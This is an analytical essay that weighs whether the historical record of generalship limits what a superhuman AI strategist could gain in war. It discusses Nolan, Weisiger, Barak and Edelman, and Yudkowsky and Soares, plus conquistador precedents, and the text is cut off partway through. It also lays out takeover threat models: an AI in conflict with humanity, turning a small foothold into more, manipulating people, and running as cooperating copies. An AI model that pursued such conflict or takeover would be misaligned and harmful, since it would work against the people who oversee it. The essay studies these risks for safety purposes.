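# What the record of wars implies about the edge a superhuman AI strategist could gain

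## The question and its terms

Military historians and statisticians have long tried to work out how much a commander affects who wins a war. Many conclude that the effect is modest, and that troop numbers, production, money and luck matter more. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the argument, because they want to know how much a machine that planned better than Napoleon could change the outcomes of wars. Optimists about AI risk think it could change them only a little, since generals of Napoleon's class change them only modestly. Pessimists think the generals are poor evidence, because the differences in ability among human commanders may be small compared with how far a machine could surpass them all.

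Napoleon is the usual test case, but an awkward one, because he lost only nine of his sixty battles, by the count in *The Generals*, an exhibit from DePaul University's special collections, and still died in exile on St Helena. The Duke of Wellington, who beat him at Waterloo, used to say that Napoleon's presence in the field was worth 40,000 men. Wellington was referring to Napoleon's political power as well as his generalship, though people generally took the remark as a measure of his genius. In an explanation that The Spectator's *Wellington's Conversations* reprinted in 1888, Wellington pointed out that Napoleon was head of state as well as head of the army. France had shaped its institutions to raise armies for conquest, and it sent all its resources to whichever theatre he commanded in person. Soldiers fought harder in front of a sovereign who might reward them with a kingdom, and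 marshals who otherwise quarrelled and worked against each other cooperated under him.

Wellington did not say how much of the 40,000 came from Napoleon's position as sovereign and how much from his skill as a general. But he rated that skill very highly, and said that studying the campaign of 1814, which Napoleon lost, had given him a greater idea of Napoleon's genius than any other.

### Battles, campaigns and wars

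A commander can win at one level of a conflict and lose at another. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* (2019) reproduces definitions of these levels by Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian who built statistical models of combat. He defines a battle as combat between major forces with opposing missions. It ends when one side accomplishes its mission or when one or both sides fail to. A battle between large forces can last from a few days to several weeks. A campaign is a phase of a war, made up of a series of operations that aims at a single strategic objective, usually within one theatre. It tends to take several months. A war is the whole armed conflict between states, coalitions or factions, fought for political or economic ends or to resist domination. It can go on for generations.

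Success means something different at each of these levels. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, but Carthage still lost the war. *Do Generals Matter?* (Nolan, 2019) argues that superior generals win battles and campaigns without delivering victory in major modern wars. *Military Power* (Biddle, 2006) separates military power from victory in war because a militarily weak but resolute state can prevail over a strong one that lacks resolve. Tactics is the use of forces in a fight, and strategy is the use of fights to achieve the war's purpose, so an AI could excel at tactics and still choose the wrong war.

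The levels also matter for the evidence. Statisticians who want a large sample of commanders study battles, because there are far more battles than wars. By Biddle's count, the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list in political science, has forty-six interstate wars for the whole twentieth century. Yet the worry about AI is mostly about wars, or conflicts on that scale. Statistics on single battles cannot show whether a small advantage in each would add up over a campaign or come to nothing against an enemy who can keep replacing lost armies.

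### Skill, strength and shares of variance

Generalship is the quality of the decisions that a force's commander makes in a battle, campaign or war. The commander effect is the change in the expected result if one commander replaced another and all else stayed the same. Researchers can't observe this effect directly, because no one can refight a battle such as Austerlitz with the same troops, weather and enemy under a different commander. Instead, they compare commanders across many battles.

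They often report their findings as a share of variance, which is the fraction of the spread in outcomes, within a given sample, that goes with the spread in one factor. The standard everyday example comes from Abelson (1985), who asked in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* how far differences in skill between major-league baseball players account for whether a player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. He took an average success rate of 27% and assumed that players' true rates have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 2.5 percentage points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance in skill is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625. The variance of a yes-or-no event that happens 27% of the time is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. Dividing the first figure by the second gives skill's share of the variance, about a third of 1%. When Abelson asked staff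 and graduate students in Yale's psychology department to guess this share, their median guess was 25%.

A commander effect is like the change in a baseball team's hits when its manager replaces one batter with another. Replacing a well-below-average player, who gets 220 hits in 1,000 attempts, with a well-above-average one, who gets 320, gains the team 100 hits, or about 45% more. Yet in a sample made up of equal numbers of these two kinds of player, skill would account for only about 1.3% of the variance in the outcome of a single attempt. Skill can therefore explain a small share of the variance even when the difference between individuals is large enough to be useful.

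The share of variance explained by skill also depends on the sample. If some ordinary office workers joined the batting line-up, that share would rise, even though the professionals batted no differently. Abelson notes in passing that major-league players are all far more skilled than the general population. Much of the disagreement about generals is over whether they are a similarly select group.

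This report contrasts generalship with material preponderance, which is superiority in troops, weapons, production and money. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises how Biddle sorted the existing theories of victory. Some explain victory by numbers and economic weight, some by better technology, and the rest by force employment, under which the summary groups tactics, doctrine, skill, experience, morale and leadership.

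Biddle defines force employment more narrowly and usefully, as the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses what it has. His main example is the "modern system", the combination of cover, dispersion, suppressing fire and independent movement by small units that armies had worked out by 1918 to survive modern firepower. An army that cannot do these things loses its soldiers before it can benefit from their numbers. Biddle argues that force employment mattered more than either technology or preponderance in twentieth-century warfare, and he reports that the standard measures of national capability predict military results no better than a coin flip.

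Evidence that non-material factors decide battles is not yet evidence for a large commander effect, because a commander inherits most of an army's force employment. Thousands of junior officers and soldiers have to learn it over years, and Biddle stresses that many states never manage it because they find the political and social consequences unacceptable. However brilliant, a plan that arrives on the eve of battle leaves no time to train a conscript army to move in small groups under fire. The same findings also count against the assumption that material strength must explain whatever generalship does not. Some of it is due to training and doctrine, some to chance, and some may be due to generalship that the available measures miss.

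### Machines that plan better than generals

A superhuman strategist is an AI that plans and decides in conflict better than the best human individuals and staffs. The definition includes staffs because a modern general has a headquarters of people who collect intelligence, work out timetables and look for flaws in the plan. An AI that could outthink only a general working alone would not qualify.

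A related idea comes from *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay that was circulating among AI safety researchers by early 2025. It proposes that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which outdo the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The essay describes this as a set of skills that includes predicting what individuals and groups will do, persuading and manipulating people, building coalitions, and acquiring resources under plans that run for years and adapt as circumstances change. It attributes such skills to the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen. An agent could have them and still be very bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand, since it could pay somebody to do that.

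This is a wider notion than a superhuman strategist. In the comments under the essay, its author explains that strategic action depends on the agent's situation. An AI sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, however clever it is, and an AI on a laptop counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the means to rival the most capable human groups. That is a sensible way to define a danger threshold, but because the definition includes resources, we can't use it to work out how far skill makes up for a lack of them, which is the point in dispute.

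As of late 2026, machines are already superhuman planners in some contests with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players of a real-time strategy game by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Results vary with the kind of system and the contest. In *Not Yet* (2026), human entrants outperformed language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields. Outside games, *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes AI as spreading widely and being put to new military and intelligence uses.

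### The argument from the generals

The optimistic reading of the historical record is the view that the small measured effect of generalship limits what superior intelligence could gain in conflict. Its supporters rarely set it out step by step. Doing so gives three premises and a conclusion:

1. Differences in skill between commanders explain a small share of the variance in the outcomes of battles and wars.
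2. That share shows how much skill can matter in war.
3. An AI strategist would be a better general and nothing more.

So the edge that an AI strategist could gain would be small.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid. The dispute is over which of them fails, if any does.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and statistical studies of battles give it a fair amount of support, but testing it requires choosing which outcome to measure. Biddle judges military capability by the forces each side destroys and preserves, the ground it takes or holds, and the time this takes, and he notes that these aims often conflict. A general who loses a hopeless battle but brings most of the army home has done something valuable, yet a table of wins and losses would record the same result if the whole army had been lost.

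Premise 2 extends the argument from commanders who have existed to one who has not. The pessimistic reading objects that the effect of generalship looks small because human commanders differ little in skill, so the record sets no limit on what a much larger gap would do. A factor can account for little of the variation in results either because it has little effect or because it hardly varies within the sample, and the share of variance alone is not enough to tell which. Optimists can reply that war may offer only limited opportunities for skill to exploit. Past some point a better plan might gain almost nothing, because the enemy adapts and the terrain stays the same.

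Premise 3 concerns the strategist's job, and Wellington's explanation of his figure of 40,000 men already gives some reason to doubt it. Much of what he credited to Napoleon's presence came from Napoleon's position as sovereign, which gave him control of the budget and promotions and made his rivals obey him. An AI that held a comparable position, or could persuade someone to let it use one, would not be limited to planning military operations. The skills listed in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* are largely those of politicians and executives. Studies that compare generals while holding the state behind them fixed don't measure these skills.

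Refuting a premise would remove one reason for thinking the edge is small, but it would not show that the edge is large. Someone could reject premise 2 and still believe, on other grounds, that an army outnumbered ten to one will lose no matter who plans its battles.

### What depends on the answer

An AI that came into conflict with humanity would probably start with very little, perhaps some money and access to computers, but no army or factories. People would have far more resources. If better strategy gives only a small edge, that advantage would protect people, and a sensible policy would concentrate on keeping it by limiting what AI systems own and control. The advantage would offer much less protection if strategy can substitute for resources on a large scale, because a capable AI could use a modest foothold to win a larger one.

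*Not all capabilities will be created equal* expects threats to human survival to arise soon after AI agents match humans at strategy, and not before. If such an agent surpassed people without either compatible goals or enforced limits on its abilities, humans would from then on be "more like pawns than players". One commenter found this suspicious, expecting AI strategists to have a limited advantage at first because their human opponents would be using many other AI tools. The commenter also doubted that even the most capable groups of people can do very much without resources, but conceded that a system with superhuman strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. The author thought humans could in principle stay ahead by improving their own tools, but did not count on it, since an AI could adopt most of the same improvements.

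A state with a superhuman strategist is a different case because it would already have an army. The question is then how large a deficit in troops and production a better plan could overcome, and whether it could let a middling power beat a great one or one great power disarm another. Governments' beliefs about this could matter well before anyone builds such a system. A government that expects a decisive advantage has a motive to race for it in secret, or to attack a rival that is about to get there first. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects real but limited military gains and therefore sees little reason to do either.

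## The case that better strategy buys only a small edge

Some optimists make an argument that doesn't depend on statistics about generals. They say that, because of the way wars work, a strategist soon meets limits that no amount of extra skill would remove. This argument could hold even if the pessimists are right that human commanders are too alike to tell us much.

### Attrition and depth

Cathal Nolan, a military historian at Boston University, was surprised to conclude that generals matter far less than military history usually suggests. In his account, attrition decides most wars between great powers. Each side wears down the other's men and equipment, and the side that can bear its losses longer tends to win. Countries can bear losses longer if they have what he calls strategic depth, which includes room to retreat, industry and people to replace losses, allies who join as the war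 goes on, and a government that can mobilise these resources and keep up morale.

Nolan's brilliant losers include Hannibal, Napoleon and Nazi Germany. Napoleon won at Austerlitz, but France was still beaten by 1815. In Nolan's view, Germany's uninterrupted triumphs from 1939 to 1941 only delayed the catastrophe of 1945. The winners often began badly. Strategic depth saved Russia in 1709 and 1812 and the Soviet Union in 1941, after defeats that might have finished a smaller country. Nolan says that "there are no geniuses in modern war" and that war would be too complex for a genius to control anyway.

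Leo Tolstoy held an early version of this view. He interrupted *War and Peace*, his novel about Napoleon's invasion of Russia, to argue that historians should leave aside kings and generals and study the countless small acts of ordinary people. Vitányi's *Tolstoy's Mathematics in "War and Peace"* describes the theory of war that goes with this argument. Tolstoy treats an army's strength as its mass multiplied by an unknown factor x, which he takes to be the men's willingness to fight and face danger, not the commander's genius. He proposes estimating this spirit from the losses on each side. If ten men kill or capture fifteen and lose four of their own, then 4x = 15y, where x is the winners' spirit and y the losers', so the winners have almost four times as much.

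As Vitányi points out, the formula fails in extreme cases. If a million men overwhelm ten and lose one, it gives the million ten times the spirit of the ten. The formula also doesn't exclude the commander from x, since an army may depend on its general much as an orchestra depends on its conductor. The same problem arises for anyone who credits a favourite cause with whatever troop numbers don't explain.

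Nolan's history is better evidence against brilliant manoeuvre than against strategy. He says the losers overrated their own operational skill and underrated the enemy's defences and resolve. Those are errors of judgement, and a better strategist would make fewer of them. Many of his winners won through a strategic choice to refuse battle, stay behind fortifications or rivers and let the aggressor exhaust himself. A superhuman strategist in Berlin in 1939 might have advised against the war. Taking that advice would have left Germany far better off, but it would not have shown that any plan could have won. So the examples suggest that a weaker power that starts a long war has a low skill ceiling (the best result that perfect decisions could reach with given forces and information), and that real governments often do much worse than that ceiling allows.

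A country also needs time to use its depth. France had an empire and a powerful ally in May 1940, but it fell in six weeks. Nolan can reply that Germany still lost the war, because the same attack could not reach Britain and the Soviet Union. An attacker would have to strike everywhere at once to leave nobody time to mobilise, and that takes forces as well as a plan. But Nolan's rule is about major wars among modern nations and coalitions, so it does not cover the Spanish conquistadors, whom pessimists often cite.

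### Why perfect play can still lose

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the lessons of past wars directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He first argues that adversaries in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. They adopt what game theory calls mixed strategies, choosing between their options at random with fixed odds. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose to such opponents a significant part of the time.

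Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, analysed two decisions of the Second World War as games. An invented example shows how this works. An attacker can strike in the north or the south. The defender has one reserve and must place it before knowing where the attack will come. The figures are the attacker's chances of breaking through.

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
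|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 20% | 60% |
| Attack in the south | 80% | 20% |

If the defender always keeps the reserve in the south, the more dangerous sector, an attacker who notices will go north and succeed 60% of the time. The defender does better by choosing at random, putting the reserve in the north 40% of the time and in the south 60% of the time. An attack in the north then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%, and an attack in the south with probability 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%, so the attacker's choice of sector makes no difference.

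The attacker can also guarantee 44%, by striking north 60% of the time and south 40%. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has a value that each side can guarantee by mixing its options in the right proportions. The numbers in the table determine that value. A superhuman attacker facing this defender would fail 56% of the time, as often as a competent human would, and could do better only by changing the numbers in the table, for instance by bringing more troops.

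The mathematics is beyond dispute, but how much it helps the defender depends on whether the defender can find the right odds and stick to them. Suppose the defender wrongly believes that the two sectors are equally vulnerable, and tosses a coin. An attacker who knows better will always go south and succeed half the time. Real staffs have no table to start from. *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003), a monograph by an American lieutenant colonel, treats solving such games as the easy part and reducing a complex military situation to a handful of numbers as the challenge.

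People are also bad at being random. Anyone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal odds will break even on average against any opponent, however clever. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 52 students each play 300 rounds against a simple program, for money. In the main version, the program kept five models of the player, which looked for patterns in the last one to five rounds, and used whichever had scored best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students. Its average margin was about 37 rounds, or one in eight, which was enough to win so consistently because the matches were long. A war offers far fewer chances for an edge of that size to add up. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a program that also works by predicting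 its opponent's choices, in a game with only two options.

Practised experts randomize better than students. *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026) reviews research on where professionals aim their serves. One study of ten matches found that the theory of mixed strategies largely explained the choices, though the players switched direction too often. Work on a broader set of matches found no significant pattern of that sort, while other researchers still found patterns in the serves of some top men. So experts can come close to the right mix. But a tennis player serves thousands of times and learns at once whether each serve worked, while a general may face a given choice only once in a career. A staff could roll dice, but its commander would then have to be willing to leave the more dangerous sector without a reserve if the roll required it.

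Even perfect randomness doesn't protect a defender against spying. An attacker who always knew where the reserve was would strike the other sector every time, and succeed 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68% of the time. A spy could supply that knowledge, but reasoning could not, because the defender's choice is random. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) teaches game theory with an example from early 1943, when the Japanese navy had to move an invasion force from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea. The Americans had already learned from radio intercepts where the fleet would start, where it was going and on what date, so they had little left to guess.

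A cleverer player may also know of moves that the opponent hasn't considered. Suppose the attacker finds a third route, through a forest that the defender thinks is impassable, with a 70% chance of success wherever the reserve is. The defender's 40–60 mix gives no protection against this route. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who is generally optimistic about these questions, concedes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy, though not its random choices, and could have strategies the opponent doesn't know about.

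Weisiger also claims, more broadly, that every strategy or tactic can be defeated. Rock-paper-scissors works this way, because its choices form a cycle in which each loses to another. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studied nine games and found that such cycles are common among middling strategies but rare near the top, where strong strategies beat weaker ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in chess games that people had played online. A counter to a very strong strategy may therefore exist, but only a player of nearly the same strength is likely to find it. The comparison with war is loose, because war has no fixed rules and its sides rarely start equal.

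Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots, because current systems combine impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning. Czarnecki and colleagues mention a case that supports this, the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. The risk of blind spots is a good reason to distrust the first systems sold as superhuman strategists, but a weaker reason to expect little from one that really is superhuman, since good strategy includes finding one's own weaknesses before the enemy does.

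### The gamble on France

Weisiger thinks that leaders who outwitted an equal usually ran risks that nobody could have judged in advance. His main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, and sent it through the wooded hills of the Ardennes while French and British forces moved into the Low Countries. If the Allied generals had seen this sooner and turned those forces round, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger says that an AGI might have identified the best possible gamble, but that the plan would still have been risky.

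A large part of a strategist's job is telling good gambles from bad ones. Germany's attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but its attack on the Soviet Union a year later failed disastrously. A planner who could reliably distinguish a 70% chance from a 40% chance would be very valuable to any government, even though three in ten of the plans rated at 70% would fail. Much of the uncertainty in 1940 was about people, because the German plan depended on how quickly Allied commanders understood what was happening. Someone who read those commanders better would have faced less risk, though a better strategist on the Allied side might have defeated the plan.

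France is a strange example to use in arguing that outwitting an equal gains little, because Germany knocked out a great power without clear superiority in troops or tanks. The optimist's best reply is that such successes are rare. Weisiger calls this one the most prominent of the past century, but nobody knows how many similar openings human generals have missed.

### Defences, countermeasures and the limits of victory

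Weisiger's argument is stronger when he turns to the battlefield. Modern firepower destroys forces that mass in one place, and attackers very rarely break through defenders who use something like Biddle's modern system and give up territory to gain time. An AGI that could simulate all this accurately might find the route through the defences with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. "All the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense", he writes. This seems right as far as it goes, because even the best planner can't avoid heavy losses if every route involves them.

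The qualifier "well-prepared" matters because many states never learn to fight in this way, and Weisiger expects the gap to grow between armies that use AI well and those that do not. A strategist facing a line too strong to attack directly would look for a way round it, perhaps by opening another front or buying off one of the enemy's allies. But better planning would also help the defender. Weisiger expects well-supplied positions that make good use of advanced AI to become even harder to take. If so, two sides with superhuman strategists might reach a stalemate.

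He then considers speed, since an AGI would certainly decide faster than people do. It might direct swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences, or watch a battlefield so closely that nothing on it could hide. He answers that every innovation prompts a counter-innovation. In Ukraine, both armies invested in jamming equipment and plain netting as drones became more important. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. Since nothing survives long under modern fire, what any system can do is limited by how fast factories can replace losses.

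The Ukrainian example involves two armies that learn at roughly the same pace. If one side could foresee the other's counter and have its next measure ready, it would hold the advantage more often than not, and the regular alternation of move and countermove would stop. The supply limit is harder to escape, because even a strategist who invents a new tactic overnight has to wait for the drones to be built. Weisiger allows that an AGI might significantly outperform people in cyber operations, where factories matter less, though he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless.

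Even if one side wins decisively in the field, Weisiger sees two further limits on what it could do with the victory. The more obvious is nuclear weapons. He argues that they are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. One successful strike could do intolerable damage, so no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power by force. This is a strong reason to doubt that a state with a better planner could dictate terms to another great power. The argument assumes that the weapons stay easier to hide than to find. AI might change that, although the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon. Nuclear deterrence is also much less useful against an AI acting for itself, which might have no cities to lose and might have copies running in the defender's own data centres.

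Weisiger also sees a political limit. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He also denies that any perfectly worded message could get policymakers, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and expects people who suspect AGI propaganda to resist harder. The history of occupations supports him, but his case on persuasion looks weaker because people quite often act against their core interests. Nolan's list of ruined aggressors consists largely of governments that convinced themselves to fight wars they could not win, and a skilled manipulator would only have to encourage a mistake that someone already wanted to make.

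### Long plans in a chaotic world

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reached a similar conclusion from the limits of prediction. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields but doubt that it would gain much from superior long-term strategy. They compare this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation beats simple methods over days to weeks. Further ahead, small uncertainties grow so large that the most elaborate model does little better than a simple rule of thumb. The affairs of companies and countries involve many hard-to-predict people over many years, so Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to yield diminishing returns there. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers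 to make a great difference and the AI chief executive to make little.

Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average.

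The Swedish figures are suggestive, but they don't measure how well people do a job, only who gets it. Voters and boards also choose leaders for charm, ambition and connections, and a group selected for several qualities will seldom be extreme in any one of them. Chief executives' intelligence scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests that intelligence does make a difference at the top.

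A more basic weakness of the weather analogy is that forecasters only watch the weather, while a strategist acts, sees what happens and plans again. A sailor who takes a month to cross an ocean with a reliable three-day forecast, renewed every morning, will usually arrive before a rival who has no forecast, even though he sets out with no idea what the weather will be in the fourth week. A strategist can also make the future easier to predict, for example by cutting off an opponent's options. So Barak and Edelman give good reasons to doubt that anyone, however clever, could carry out a fixed ten-year plan full of intricate moves, but much less reason to think that ten years of slightly better decisions would bring no advantage.

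Barak and Edelman are more persuasive when they argue that people facing a scheming AI would have powerful AI tools of their own, with only short-term goals, to write secure software and test plans. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so human leaders could follow an adviser's reasoning rather than trust it blindly. It is less clear that people would remain useful members of such a team. In a footnote, they recall that teams of a human and a chess program beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of that type since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, arrived, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

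*AI will change the world but won't take it over* dismisses superhuman persuasion with the joke that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy replied that a person is clearly better at this than another dog would be, since a person can think of distracting the animal.

Barak has since moved to a different kind of optimism. In 2022 he and Edelman called it an open question whether AI that plans over years could exist, and argued that training it would be hard because the useful feedback may shrink exponentially as the task gets longer. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages, and he says the model can clearly conceive and execute long-term plans. A proof,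 unlike a war, has no opponent trying to disrupt it, so the result weakens the claim about training but not the one about chaos.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), also by Barak, argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak doubts that a lack of intelligence usually holds attackers back. He thinks more intelligence would have helped the defenders most at Pearl Harbor and on 11 September 2001, and that attackers better at calculating the consequences might never have struck. But he writes that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, we would be doomed.

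Barak now expects people to be safe if the AI systems on their side have more computing power behind them than the hostile ones, and if people use that advantage wisely. This is far from claiming that superior strategy gains little, since someone who believed that intelligence gave only a small edge in conflict would have much less reason to care which side had more of it.

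## The case that the human record understates better strategy

Pessimists can accept most of what Nolan and other historians say about generals, because people planned both sides of every war on record. Napoleon and the mediocre generals he beat had the same kind of brain and learned from much the same examples. On this view, nobody has yet found out what happens when one side plans far better than the other.

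A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, applies the same reasoning to intelligence in general, and expects it to be the most important factor only when the gap is large. Another reader doubts that a large gap has such a predictable effect. This reader's five-year-old can't trick her parent, but being cleverer doesn't give the child the same advantage over the family's much less clever cats. People are also far cleverer than rats and haven't got rid of them, although people in Britain did get rid of wolves once they made a serious effort. Contests with animals are weak evidence about strategy, because people use guns and poison in them as well as plans.

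### What a large gap would look like

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most extreme version of the pessimistic view. Their book *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) compares a war between people and superintelligent machines to a match between the best human chess players and modern chess programs. According to the book's summary, the machines would win "without allowing the conflict to be close or even especially interesting".

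*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to the book, uses chess to explain how skill can make up for a lack of resources. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could give most people a rook and still beat them. The bigger the gap in skill, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game even. If great generals were better than their opponents by the equivalent of a pawn, we could learn little from their careers about a player who could give away a queen.

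In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a way to recognise a large gap. They call Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she falls short of her goals. A chess player slightly better than you will usually win, but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognise. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to you, you should look at the board again to find out what you missed.

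Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will be unable to tell where a superintelligence's mistakes lie, though they don't expect it to be infallible. No general in history comes close to meeting this standard. Armand de Caulaincourt, Napoleon's former ambassador in St Petersburg, rightly warned him against invading Russia in 1812. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that nobody on Earth has a worldwide reputation for never doing stupid things in general. Their best real example outside games is the stock market. The price of a heavily traded share may well be wrong, but hardly anyone can say in which direction, because people who could would trade on their knowledge until the price moved.

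Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about a Mr Humman, who thinks he is a top-tier chess player because he is near the top of his small town's club. Pessimists think military historians are like a statistician who has only that club's results and so can't tell how any member would do against Magnus Carlsen.

Even Carlsen can't win if he gives up too many pieces. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence that plays chess with only its king and pawns and loses to an ordinary player. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with this and still say that humanity's lead over an AI would be more like a rook than a whole set of pieces. The chess example doesn't show which it would be. Their chapter on the subject is titled "We'd Lose", according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, but a review in Lawfare lists the success of an AI revolt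 among the questions they leave open.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that can be tested before a superintelligence exists. Their main target is its claims about what AI systems will want, but the complaint also applies to its claims about conflict. If only a contest across an enormous gap in ability counts as evidence, no history can count against the pessimists. A reader replied that arguments about machines nobody has built have to rest on logic. But the pessimists' view does imply something testable, which is that the advantage should grow as the gap widens. Contests across medium-sized gaps ought to show this.

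Barnett and his colleagues also see a long continuum from a powerless agent to one that could easily take over the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could just switch it off, but it couldn't conquer anyone. If AI systems pass through that middle range slowly, people will see how much a moderate advantage in strategy achieves before they face a large advantage.

Another critic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, thinks the pessimists confuse intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and much less from brilliant scheming. A reader answered that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical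 copies, which would cooperate without first having to win each other's trust. But the AI would still have to deal with everyone else.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

No one has ever fought a war against a superhuman strategist, so pessimists look for the closest precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed one in 2020 in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was arguing against a claim he had heard from several people he respected, that an agent can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined.

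Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. He fought some of the peoples he met on the way inland, allied with others who resented Aztec rule, and asked for an audience with the emperor. Then he took the emperor hostage in his own palace and governed through him.

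Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice its size soon arrived to arrest him. He left some men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. By the time he got back, the capital was rising against the Spaniards. In the summer of 1520 they fought their way out at night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, 16 cannons and 13 boats. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Cortés and his allies took the city, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies.

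Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic and a civil war had just ravaged it. The emperor Atahualpa, who had recently defeated his brother, agreed to a meeting because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. For months the Spaniards gave orders through him. Then they killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Their next puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and did not fully control the region until 1572.

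Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled that trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo writes in his essay that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, which overstates his progress. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Taking Goa, Malacca and Hormuz was still remarkable for a small country on the far side of Africa.

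Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from around the same time, and found Afonso's when he went looking for one. He argues that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't all be due to luck, and that it would be odd for that corner to have produced so many geniuses. He attributes the conquests to better technology combined with what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning.

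### Disease, steel and allies

Matthew Barnett, later one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied in 2020 that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox killed much of the population, including Atahualpa's predecessor as Inca emperor and that emperor's heir, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Barnett thought that a society hardly exists after losing 90% of its people, because its chain of command collapses.

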